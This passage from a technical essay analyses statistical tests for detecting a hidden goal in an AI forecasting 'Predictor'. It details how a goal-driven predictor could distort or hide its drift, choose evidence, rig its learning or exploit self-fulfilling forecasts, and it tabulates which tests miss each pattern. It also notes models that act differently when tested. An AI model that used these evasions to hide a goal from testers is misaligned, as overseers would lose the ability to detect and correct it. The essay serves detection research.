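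Their results also suggest that a rising belief might level off early. When they changed the previous estimate shown to the model but kept the medical evidence the same, each additional 10 points raised the new estimate by about 3. If a model kept only that fraction of its earlier bias and added one point at each step, the bias would never exceed about 1.4 points. For the bias to keep growing, a predictor would have to carry over nearly all of its previous answer, or use a clue such as the date to work out how far the sequence had run. With the memoryless Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, a tester can prevent this carryover by leaving earlier answers out of the context.

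### Exaggeration in both directions

Some goals favour decisive answers, whatever the conclusion. People rarely act on a forecast of 60%, so a predictor with the goal of influencing events might exaggerate in both directions. The exaggerator described earlier, which goes from 50% to 90% or 10% when the evidence warrants 70% or 30%, passes a test of the average change at that step.

The predictor fails at the next report. Suppose it has gone to 90%, and a second, independent report of the same strength arrives. The first report warranted 70%, so the second has a 58% chance of being favourable. If the predictor exaggerates again, it goes to 98.8% after a favourable report and back to 50% after an unfavourable one. Its average credence is then about 78%, a fall of 12 points. A predictor that has gone to 10% rises by 12 points on average.

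These changes cancel if the tester pools them, so the tester has to sort the cases by present answer. The regression then gives a slope of about −0.29 and a recovered target of 50%. The predictor starts at 50% but doesn't favour it as an answer, which is another reason to be careful with recovered targets near the average starting credence.

### Raising today's answer to match

A predictor could hide the drift by raising its present answer to the average of its biased later answers. With the pull toward 90%, it would answer 58% today and 74% or 42% tomorrow. Tomorrow's two answers are equally likely, so the updated-answer check finds no drift.

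But if its conditional answers are still the honest 70% and 30%, they average 50%, and the conditional-answer check gives a residual of 8 points. The predictor can remove this residual in two obvious ways.

- It can raise the probability of a favourable report from 50% to 70%, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. But its updated answers then average 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 64.4%, so a drift of 6.4 points returns. Records of past inspections may also contradict the 70%.

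- It can change its conditional answers to 74% and 42%. Both checks then pass for this claim, but other answers have to change too. The chance that the report is favourable and the bridge reopens becomes 0.5 × 0.74 = 37%, up from 35%. The chance of a favourable report, given that the bridge will reopen, becomes 0.37/0.58 = 64%, down from 70%. A tester can compare this last figure with inspection records for bridges that have reopened.

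The same problem arises for any other list of reports that might bear on the claim, such as the possible results of the next budget vote. The honest answers for each list average to 50%, so a predictor that answers 58% must distort at least one answer in every list to match its 58%. The tester can choose the lists after the predictor answers 58%, and a predictor without memory has to keep its distortions consistent across separate calls.

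Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023), in *Coherent Distorted Beliefs*, work out which general rules for bending beliefs can meet a demand like this. They require the result to be the same whether a person bends her beliefs and then learns that some possibilities are false, or learns this first and then bends what remains. Under some mild conditions, only one family of rules qualifies:

```
bent probability = (weight for the possibility) × (honest probability)^power, rescaled to total 100%
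```

The weights and the power must stay the same whatever the person learns. The pull toward 90% isn't in this family because it gives 18% to a claim the evidence has ruled out, and multiplying zero by a weight would leave it at zero. A predictor that uses fixed weights alone can pass all of these checks, and *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) shows that such a distortion amounts to Bayesian updating from a different starting belief.

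### How large a distortion has to be

Ordinary incoherence can hide a residual of 8 percentage points. The gap between 50% and 58% is 0.32 in log-odds, which is about four times the mean residual that Potash found for GPT-6.1 Sol but slightly less than the mean for Claude Haiku 5.5.

A consistent direction isn't proof of a goal either. On claims with several linked parts and evidence described in words, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were 0.32 log-odds below the weighted averages, so an ordinary bias can be as large as this distortion. *OptimismBench* (2026) found a directional bias in the probability judgments of all 16 models it tested, toward good outcomes in 14 of them and toward bad outcomes in Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. The direction seemed to depend on post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

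Asking more linked questions gives a goal-driven distortion more places to show up, but it also increases the incoherence that a goal doesn't cause. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models to forecast events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The forecasts were more incoherent when the events had richer logical links, and irrelevant details could increase the incoherence tenfold. A tester therefore needs a comparison set of questions with the same structure and amount of detail, on topics where the suspected goal gives the predictor no reason to prefer an answer. The difference in incoherence between the two sets is the evidence for a goal.

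### Experiments with planted biases

No published experiment seems to have given a language model a favoured later credence and then checked whether these tests find it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) builds the same pull toward a target into simulated people, but it does so to make the simulations more realistic and doesn't test whether an outsider could detect the pull.

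*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) planted biases in a model and searched for them, though not in belief updating. The researchers used the system prompt to tell Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour cases with certain features, either openly or without mentioning this in its reasoning. Their automated search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and got the direction right every time.

The closest test of updating comes from *Martingale Score*, which prompted models to argue only for their existing belief. This instruction encourages stubbornness rather than favoring a particular conclusion. In step-by-step forecasts, it doubled the average slope from 0.031 to 0.062, and the slope rose in five of the six models. On contested opinions, the average rose only from 0.100 to 0.112, and the paper reviews included the three negative slopes mentioned earlier. The score therefore detected this openly planted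 bias, but not reliably outside forecasting.

He and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o from April 2025 that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. Without a system prompt, its slopes were 0.016 for forecasts and 0.070 for contested opinions, compared with 0.002 and 0.067 for the version tested in May. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed between the two tests, but the flattery that led to the withdrawal barely showed in the score, possibly because the model flatters only when a user has given an opinion.

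Li and colleagues planted beliefs about a coin, though not preferences. When a prompt told a model the probability of heads, no amount of new evidence shifted its answer to one question, but for another question with the same correct answer, the stated probability carried only as much weight as 54 tosses. An experimenter would therefore need to check that a planted target affects answers to more than one wording before concluding that the test is at fault for missing it.

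A direct experiment would be fairly simple. One team could give a model a secret favoured answer on half of a set of topics, through fine-tuning or the system prompt. A second team could then run the tests on all the topics without knowing which half was affected. As an easier first step, the first team could replace each of an ordinary model's later answers with 0.8 times the answer plus 0.18, which moves it a fifth of the way towards 0.9. That would show how much data the tests need to detect a pull amid a real model's errors, but a model that pursued the target itself might not leave such a regular pattern.

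## Goal-driven patterns the tests let through

A predictor can also serve a goal without mishandling any evidence. If it can influence which evidence it receives, it can favor evidence that suits the goal and then update on it perfectly. A forecaster with a search tool can do this when it decides what to look up, and an assistant can do it when it recommends which inspection officials should order. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose only answers questions, but other software may still choose what goes into the Predictor's context.

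### Choosing the investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and will convict if her credence reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

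An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven innocent ones:

```
chance of an incriminating result = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6
credence in guilt after it        = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5
credence in guilt otherwise       = 0
average later credence            = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3
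```

The judge now convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She updates correctly. Her average later credence equals her current one, and her expected movement of 0.06 equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty, so she also passes the movement test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor could produce any other set of later credences in the same way, provided that they average to the present one. Suppose the judge's credence in guilt is p, and the prosecutor wants it to become q with probability t. He needs a test result that occurs with probability q × t/p if the defendant is guilty and (1 − q) × t/(1 − p) if she is innocent. With q = 0.5, t = 0.6 and p = 0.3, these are 1 and 3/7, as above. Bayes's rule therefore puts no limit on the later credences except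 that they average to the present one. In practice, the error rates of real forensic tests also limit what he can produce.

This doesn't help with every goal. If the prosecutor valued every percentage point of the judge's credence equally, no investigation would help him, because her average credence can't change. He gains because her decision changes at 50%. A fall from 30% to zero doesn't hurt him, since she was going to acquit anyway. Officials who pay for repairs whenever a bridge's forecast is at least 50% create the same opportunity.

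The prosecutor's best investigation leaves a pattern in the judge's beliefs. When she acquits, she is certain of innocence, and when she convicts, her belief is exactly at the threshold for conviction. A tester who knows the threshold for a decision could look for forecasts that bunch just above it or drop far below. The tester could also look at the investigations that the predictor passed over. A full investigation would have reduced the judge's uncertainty by 0.21, more than three times as much as the one she got. Neither check involves averages, and cost might explain why the predictor passed over a more informative investigation.

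### A ceiling on high credences

The equality does limit how often this can succeed. An investigation could raise the judge's credence from 30% to 50% at most 60% of the time. In general, if the present credence is p, the chance that it will ever reach r is at most p/r.

To see why, imagine following a credence and stopping as soon as it reaches r, or at the end of the sequence if it never does. By the martingale property, the average credence at the stopping point is still p. The cases that reach r contribute at least r each, and the others can't contribute less than zero:

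```
p ≥ (chance of reaching r) × r + (chance of not reaching r) × 0
chance of reaching r ≤ p / r
```

A probability that starts at 10% therefore has at most about an 11% chance of ever reaching 90%. The limit on the imaginary bettor's winnings is the same result. If she buys a ticket for 10 cents and later sells it for 90, she multiplies her money by nine, and she has at most a one in nine chance of doing that.

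One claim that goes from 10% to 90% proves little, but a tester who follows many claims can count how many do. Suppose 200 separate claims start at 10%. On average, no more than about 22 of them should ever reach 90%, and if 31 or more do, chance alone would produce that result less than 5% of the time. If the claims start at different credences, the tester finds the limit on the average by dividing each starting credence by the target credence and adding up the results. For an election with many candidates, the starting credences add up to 100%, so on average no more than five candidates can ever reach 20%. *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) compares a version of this rule, the "serious candidates principle", with market prices.

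The ceiling helps catch a predictor that needs a high forecast only briefly. Suppose the predictor raises its forecast for a bridge to 90% for the day of the vote on repair money, then lets it fall back. Comparing the first forecast with the last would miss the temporary rise. But if the predictor does this for a quarter of the claims that start at 10%, it exceeds the ceiling of 11%.

Random error can also break the ceiling, because the test uses the highest reading. If the honest credence stays at 80% for fifty days and each day's reading has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points, there is about a 68% chance that at least one reading will be 90% or more. The tester should take several fresh readings whenever an answer crosses the line, and count the claim only if their average crosses it too.

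A wrong starting credence is harder to deal with. The well predictor starts at 30% and goes to 77.4% after a positive test, so no more than 39% of wells should get there. In the district where half of the wells are contaminated, 45% do, although the predictor follows Bayes's rule. The tester can largely avoid this problem by counting only claims that turn out false. When a credence reaches r, the predictor gives the claim at most a 1 − r chance of being false. The chance that a claim both reaches r and is false is therefore at most (p/r) × (1 − r), and dividing by the chance that it is false gives:

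```
chance of reaching r, if the claim is false ≤ p × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − p))
```

For the wells this is 12.5%. Only 10% of clean wells test positive, regardless of how many wells in the district are contaminated. The starting credence no longer has to match the real frequency, as long as the predictor is right about how often favourable reports arrive when the claim is false. *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts* (2026) uses a statistic of this kind, the highest forecast reached before an event fails to happen. If forecasts start at 10%, they should reach 90% for no more than about 1.2% of false claims.

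### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

A Bayesian who starts at 10% can't be sure of reaching 90%, whatever data she plans to collect and whenever she plans to stop. So controlling the data doesn't let anyone exceed the ceiling by making the conclusion certain in advance. Statisticians call this reasoning to a foregone conclusion, and it does work with ordinary significance tests if the researcher keeps checking for long enough.

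An onlooker who starts with a different credence can't be sure that the researcher will get there either, if the two agree on how the data arise. Suppose the researcher starts at 10% and the onlooker at 50%. If the claim is true, the researcher may be certain to reach 90% eventually. If it is false, her chance of getting there is at most 1.2%. The onlooker therefore gives her at most a 50.6% chance of reaching 90% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.012).

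Starting distributions that spread evenly over an infinite range, and so can't add up to 100%, are an exception. A researcher who uses one for an unknown average can keep collecting data until her 95% range excludes zero. If the data follow a bell curve, she is certain to reach that point even if the true average is zero. This shouldn't matter for a predictor that gives ordinary probabilities to yes-or-no claims.

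### Fishing for welcome evidence

In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, the philosopher Bernhard Salow imagines someone who wants to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. This person might try to arrange an inquiry that he expects, on average, to yield evidence that they like him. Salow argues that nobody can do this knowingly.

A person can't expect to push his beliefs in a chosen direction by selecting his evidence if he properly accounts for the selection. Suppose someone who wants to doubt evolution reads a creationist book and avoids the biology textbook. He already expects the book to contain facts that are awkward for evolution, and his present view should allow for them. If the facts are less awkward than he expected, the book will strengthen the case for evolution. The same applies to a jury that has heard only the prosecution. Asking a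 loyal friend to speak up only if the news is good doesn't help either, because silence then becomes bad news.

The same thing happens if a search tool passes clean inspection reports to the bridge predictor and withholds reports of cracks. Suppose the two kinds of report are equally likely, and that a clean report warrants an answer of 70% and a report of cracks warrants 30%. If the predictor treats a missing report as no evidence, it will answer 70% after a clean report and 50% otherwise, so its average later answer will be 60%, up from 50% today. If it accounts for the filter, it will answer 30% when no report arrives, and its average later answer will stay at 50%.

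Salow points out that people tend to give too little weight to how their evidence was selected, so one-sided reading can change their minds without giving them better evidence. If a predictor also chooses which documents its users see, its own answers could satisfy the equality while the users' beliefs drift, and only a test of the users would detect the drift.

A stopping rule doesn't guarantee evidence for a and favoured hypothesis, though it too can look like a way to fish for it. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it until heads are in the lead. She is certain to stop with more heads than tails, but a long wait counts against the biased coin, because heads would probably have taken the lead early if the coin were biased. If the first toss is heads, the result favours the biased coin by a factor of 1.2. If she stops at six heads and five tails,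 it slightly favours the fair coin, and at fifty heads and forty-nine tails it favours the fair coin by about six to one.

Salow accepts that a person who cares only about reaching some level of support can gain by gathering evidence only until she reaches it. If she starts at 50%, this gives her up to a 56% chance of reaching 90%. Like the prosecutor, she improves her chance of getting what she wants, while her expected level of support stays at 50%.

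Salow assumes that people can tell what evidence they have, which some philosophers reject. On one view, looking at a red wall gives conclusive evidence that it is red, while looking at a white wall under a red light gives no evidence and no sign that anything is wrong. A friend could then paint a white wall red if the colleagues' opinion is favourable and shine a red light on it if not, so that looking at the wall could bring good news but never bad news. Salow thinks this is absurd and rejects the view. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, accepts that an inquiry can be rationally biased when the possible pieces of evidence don't form a partition. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, argues that predictable shifts can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning the right response to it isn't obvious.

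The first dispute matters less for a language model, because the tester can save the exact text the model received. The second is harder to dismiss, because a long report in vague language might be ambiguous in Dorst's sense, and some drift after it might then be reasonable. Ambiguity is much less likely to justify drift after a form with one box ticked.

### Influence on the outcome

A system that acts in the world can change the facts it is learning about, as well as choose which evidence it sees. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns which goal its designers want it to pursue while already acting on what it has learned. Such an agent can gain by steering its learning toward a goal that is easy to achieve.

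Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor, so the child would prefer to hear "banker". The table shows how likely the child is to hear "banker" in three situations.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father |
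|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | 100% | 0% |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "ask the mother". Learning is riggable if the agent's expected later belief depends on its policy, and unriggable otherwise. Learning is riggable in the last row, because the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask, and unriggable in the other two. Armstrong and colleagues also define a stricter property than unriggability. They call learning uninfluenceable if the right answer depends only on facts the agent can't affect, so its actions can only help it discover those facts. Only learning in the first row is uninfluenceable.

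If a belief is about a fact that the agent can't affect, the expected later belief must be the same under every policy. Write h for a possible history, meaning everything the agent does and observes. The law of total probability gives:

```
P(claim) = sum over histories h of P(h | policy) × P(claim | h)
```

The policy doesn't appear on the left side, so the right side can't depend on it. If asking the mother and asking the father lead to different averages, at most one of those averages can equal the present belief. Unriggability is therefore a stronger condition than the martingale property under the agent's actual policy, because the average must also stay the same under every policy the agent didn't choose.

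Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid, with money above the starting square, a stethoscope below it, and a parent on each side. Each step lost the agent 0.1 points. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still went to ask her before taking the money, which lowered its score from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither of them, so its goal stayed undecided, and it took the money. This scored 4.9 points under its own undecided goal but −0.1 by the parents' standard, by which fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

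A riggable learner can even accept a sure loss. If asking the mother lowered the child's score by one point under both goals, the child would still ask her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor. This resembles a Dutch book. Armstrong and colleagues prove more generally that learning is riggable exactly when some relabelling of the possible goals would make the best policy worse than another policy under every goal.

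One remedy is to make the agent learn about something it can't influence. An agent told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour can put its own instructions there. If it is told instead to follow the instructions that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by doing this. Testers can do the same with a predictor by asking how likely an event is if nobody sees the forecast.

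### Comparing sources of evidence

A tester can also use unriggability to check a predictor by comparing two sources of evidence, such as an engineer's inspection and a log from sensors on the bridge. The tester works out the expected later credence for each source. Both should equal the present credence, so they should equal each other. The comparison doesn't use the predictor's present answer, which helps if the predictor may have adjusted that answer to hide a drift.

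The predictor that ignores half of each fall goes from 50% to an average of 57.5% after an inspection that warrants either 80% or 20%. If the sensor log is weaker and warrants either 60% or 40%, the predictor goes to 60% or 45%, an average of 52.5%. Comparing the two averages exposes the bias, because they differ by five points. This check misses the pull toward 90%, because that predictor's average is 58% after any source. The updated-answer check catches the pull, so the two checks work best together.

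The test requires that neither source affect the outcome. Driving heavy lorries onto the bridge would test its strength but might also damage it, so a good predictor should expect to end up less confident, on average, that the bridge will hold than if someone reads the sensor log. The choice of source also mustn't reveal anything about the outcome. If officials order an inspection only when they suspect cracks, the order itself is evidence of cracks. The tester can avoid this by choosing the source at random and telling the predictor so.

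The same comparison can measure a forecast's influence on the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is 20% or less, but a 90% chance if the forecast is higher, because depositors will rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 90% are both correct once published. A predictor whose goal is served by the bank's failure can answer 90%, and it will be perfectly calibrated and can satisfy every equality. This is why Bengio and colleagues want each query to have a single correct answer. The tester can ask how likely the bank is to fail if a 5% forecast is published, and how likely if a 90% forecast is published. The difference between the two answers measures the forecast's influence, but it doesn't show which outcome serves the predictor's goal.

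Equal averages don't rule out manipulation. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one for losing instead. With or without the swap, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for a white win, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

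The tester can catch this with a joint claim, "the agent plays white and gets the reward for a white win". Its probability is 50% without the swap and zero with it. A joint claim also separates the first two rows of the table of parents. If the parents answer independently, the chance that the child learns "banker" although the mother would have said "doctor" is zero when the child asks the mother and 25% when it asks the father. On the grid, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It scored an average of 2.45 by the mother's standard, but could have scored 5.0 by asking her. However, the tester has to think of the right joint claim from a great many possible ones.

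The prosecutor passes this check too, since every investigation he could order leaves the judge's average credence at 30%.

### A slanted starting point

A predictor that reasons perfectly from a slanted starting distribution satisfies every equality. Suppose half of all closed bridges reopen, but the predictor starts at 80%. Inspections are favourable for 70% of the bridges that will reopen and 30% of those that won't. Using these correct rates, the predictor gives a favourable report a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Its credence will be 0.56/0.62, or 90.3%, after a favourable report and 0.24/0.38, or 63.2%, after an unfavourable one, and the probability-weighted average is 80%. Adding joint claims or other lists of reports won't reveal the slant, because all the predictor's answers come from one probability distribution, so the tester needs records of real bridges. The predictor's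 own assessment of its calibration won't reveal the slant either. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) explains that Bayesian forecasters always assign probability 1 to turning out to be calibrated, although in a technical sense they typically fail.

### Patterns and tests

The table applies to a tester who has enough questions to average out noise and who weights reports by the predictor's own probabilities. The sequence tests track credences over several reports and include the ceiling and the regression of changes on present answers. "Added data" means that a test catches the pattern only with the data listed in the last column.

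| Pattern | Conditional-answer check | Updated-answer check | Sequence tests | Source comparison | Data to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward a favoured answer | missed | caught | caught | missed | — |
| Discounting unwelcome reports | missed | caught | caught | caught | — |
| Small push at every update | missed | added data | caught | added data | answers after many updates |
| Exaggeration in both directions | missed | added data | caught | added data | joint claims |
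| Pull, with every earlier answer raised to match | caught | missed | missed | missed | — |
| The same, with conditional answers altered too | added data | missed | missed | missed | other lists of reports, records of past cases |
| Brief rise to a high answer | missed | missed | caught | missed | — |
| Unwelcome reports secretly withheld from the predictor | missed | added data | added data | added data | the withheld reports |
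| Evidence chosen to cross a threshold | missed | missed | missed | missed | none for these tests, though the rejected investigations may give it away |
| Tilting the outcome (riggable learning) | missed | missed | missed | caught | — |
| Choosing between self-fulfilling answers | missed | missed | missed | added data | answers that suppose each forecast is public |
| Swapping outcomes while averages stay equal | missed | missed | missed | added data | joint claims |
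| Slanted starting distribution | missed | added data | added data | added data | real frequencies of reports and outcomes |

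## What a failure or a pass shows

The table of patterns assumes that the tester has enough questions to average out noise. Suppose a tester wants to detect a drift of two percentage points, and single updates have a standard deviation of 20 points because real news moves forecasts a lot. The tester accepts a 5% chance of faulting a predictor with no drift, and wants an 80% chance of catching one that drifts by two points. The number of independent questions must then be:

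```
n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / drift)²
  = (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.02)²
  = 784
```

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With 784 questions, the average change has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the tester reports drift if the average is more than 1.4 points from zero.

Detecting a one-point drift would take 3,136 questions, while detecting the eight-point pull described earlier would take only 49. A tester who supplies every possible report also needs far fewer questions, because each one then yields a full weighted average, and the result no longer depends on which report the predictor happens to see. If the gaps between direct answers and these averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, 49 questions are enough to detect a two-point drift.

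Related questions count for less than independent ones. A storm that delays repairs to one bridge probably delays repairs to others in the same district. If the questions come in groups of m, and changes within a group have a correlation of r, then:

```
effective number = number of questions / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
```

With 784 questions in groups of eight and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 784/2.4, or about 327. The tester would need 1,882 questions in total to reach an effective number of 784. Adding questions about the same few districts hardly helps, because with 20 districts the effective number can never exceed 20/0.2 = 100. That is enough to detect a drift of 5.6 points, but not a drift of 2 points.

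Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester runs 20 independent tests on a sound predictor, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Using a threshold of 0.25% for each test brings that chance back to about 5%, but it raises the number of questions needed from 784 to about 1,490. A tester can instead search half of the questions for suspicious patterns and test only the most suspicious one on the other half. *Martingale Score* found significant slopes in 48 of 54 tests. Chance alone would produce about three, so false alarms can't explain the paper's main result.

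### Ordinary causes of drift

Even if chance can't explain a drift, a goal is only one possible cause. The table lists four ordinary ones.

| Cause | What the drift looks like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | It appears when the wording, order or layout changes, even if the new text contains no information | Keep the layout fixed, or vary it at random |
| Lost context | Later answers move toward the usual frequency for claims of that kind, especially in long conversations | Restore the missing text and ask again |
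| Weak probabilistic reasoning | Errors grow with the number of linked parts, and remain when invented names replace real ones | Simplify the question, or provide a tool for the calculation |
| Under-confident first answers | Answers above 50% rise and answers below 50% fall | Compare both sets of answers with outcomes; the later ones should be better calibrated |

Lost context can easily be mistaken for a pull toward a favoured answer. Suppose half of all closed bridges reopen, and a predictor uses early inspection reports to give some bridges an 80% chance of reopening and others 20%. If the software deletes the reports, every answer moves to about 50%, and the regression estimates a target of 50%. For wells in a region where 30% are contaminated, the same fault produces a target of 30%. A target that matches the usual frequency for each topic suggests lost context rather than a goal, which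 would pull answers toward whatever serves it.

When a claim starts below 50%, correcting an under-confident answer would lower it further, but a goal that favours "yes" would raise it. A tester who uses only claims that start above 50% can't tell under-confidence from such a goal.

### Looking for a direction

If a predictor has a goal, its forecasts should drift toward whatever serves that goal, even on otherwise unrelated topics. For example, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes the risk that a predictor could favour answers that lead people to give it more computing power. Such a predictor should grow more confident that a larger model will speed up drug trials, and less confident that a small model will predict floods as well as a large one.

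There is little reason to expect ordinary errors to follow this pattern. An optimistic predictor, for example, would raise its forecasts for both claims, because both would be good news. The list of questions should therefore include many where the outcome that serves the goal is bad news for everyone else.

The tester has to write down the expected directions before seeing any results. Otherwise, if forecasts drift on ten topics, someone can always invent a goal that favours those ten directions. If each direction is equally likely, a list written in advance would match all ten by luck only once in 1,024 times. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems is hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls.

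*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats defining goals precisely enough to measure them as an unsolved problem. A tester can avoid part of this dispute by testing only whether a particular preference explains the predictor's errors better than ordinary causes do.

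One way to test it is to compare the suspected model with a reference model:

1. Before the test, mark each question +1 if the suspected goal favours a higher forecast and −1 if it favours a lower one.

2. Pair each question with a neutral one that has the same structure and starting credence, and give both the same mark.

3. Put both sets of questions to the suspected model and to a reference model, such as a version from before the training stage that might have created the goal.

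4. Multiply each change in credence by its mark, then average the results.

Here are some illustrative averages, in percentage points:

| Model | Questions that bear on the goal | Neutral questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | +3.5 | +1.0 | 2.5 |
| Reference model | +1.5 | +0.8 | 0.7 |

The goal hypothesis has to explain the remaining 2.5 − 0.7 = 1.8 points. Comparison with the neutral questions removes errors caused by the questions' structure. Comparison with the reference model removes errors that both models make about computing, perhaps because both learned from the same enthusiastic articles. But if the reference model has the same goal, subtracting its result also removes the evidence for that goal, so the tester should use several reference models with different training.

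This comparison needs more data because it combines four averages. Detecting a two-point effect would take 3,136 questions in each set if all the changes were independent. If both models read the same reports and their changes have a correlation of 0.8, 627 questions in each set are enough, because much of the effect of the news cancels.

A more direct test is to change which forecasts serve the goal. The tester could tell the predictor in a random half of the prompts that a forecast above 50% will lead its operator to buy more computers, and in the other half that a forecast below 50% will. The forecast should concern an event that neither it nor the purchase can affect, such as whether it will rain tomorrow in a distant town. If the predictor's errors reverse direction when the incentive does, ordinary causes of error become much less plausible.

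The suspected goal becomes less likely if the errors don't reverse, if the same drift appears in the neutral questions and in the reference model, or if the drift disappears once the tester restores the missing context. A small average is evidence against the goal only if the test was precise enough. An estimate of 0.2 points with a 95% range from −0.5 to 0.9 is good evidence against a three-point effect, but a range from −4 to 4.4 is consistent with both no effect and a three-point effect. These results concern only the goal that the tester wrote down, so the predictor might still have a different one.

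### How far a result should move a suspicion

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a predictor has a hidden goal. Suppose also that a goal-free predictor passes a set of tests 95% of the time and a goal-driven one passes 60% of the time. After a pass, Bayes's rule gives:

```
P(goal | pass) = (0.1 × 0.60) / (0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.95)
               = 0.060 / 0.915
               = 6.6%
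```

The suspicion falls by only about a third, because most goal-driven predictors pass too. The 60% is illustrative, but the previous section described several goal-driven patterns that these tests miss. If only 10% of goal-driven predictors passed, a pass would reduce the suspicion to 1.2%. The planted-goal experiment proposed earlier could measure the actual pass rate.

Training a predictor on the same checks makes a pass less informative, because even a goal-driven predictor can learn to satisfy them. A model that recognises the test can also answer honestly during it and dishonestly at other times. Bengio told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that the most advanced systems already behave differently when they know they are being tested.

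Repeating the tests may not help much, because a predictor that starts from a slanted distribution and updates perfectly will pass every time. If every pass were independent, five in a row would reduce the suspicion from 10% to about 1.1%. If instead all the goal-driven predictors that pass once keep passing, five passes leave the suspicion at about 8%. This is higher than after one pass, because a goal-free predictor has a 5% chance of failing each test by accident and so only a 77% chance of passing all five.

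A failure can be much stronger evidence. With the original pass rates, one failure raises the suspicion from 10% to 47%. But if ordinary faults make goal-free predictors fail 30% of the time, a failure raises it only to 13%. Current language models are often incoherent for ordinary reasons, so a failed consistency check is weak evidence of goals until the tester has ruled those reasons out.

### The argument from coordinated errors

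Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor should be very unlikely in the first place. They consider a Predictor behind a guardrail that withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. They call a Predictor dangerous if, according to the honest posterior, deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of that harm above a set limit.

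The argument is that the Predictor could cause a serious harm that is hard to bring about only by underestimating risk on many related questions in a mutually consistent way. Very few randomly initialised networks would show that pattern of errors. Training rewards a Predictor for matching the posterior and never for the effects of its answers, so training does not directly favour the dangerous pattern.

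To put this in numbers, Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. They prove that:

```
chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R
```

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

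They illustrate R with a Predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments for each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio makes a similar point with the board game Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, a random player has a 10^−200 chance of finding 100 good moves in a row.

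The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The harm requires many coordinated errors or very large ones. Isolated honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people fall outside the argument.

- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss, and training doesn't make them much more common by accident.

- Nothing in training rewards or selects a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, including the choice of which version to keep.

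- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the Predictor toward harm.

- The honest posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail, even if many small risks added up.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

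### Objections and replies

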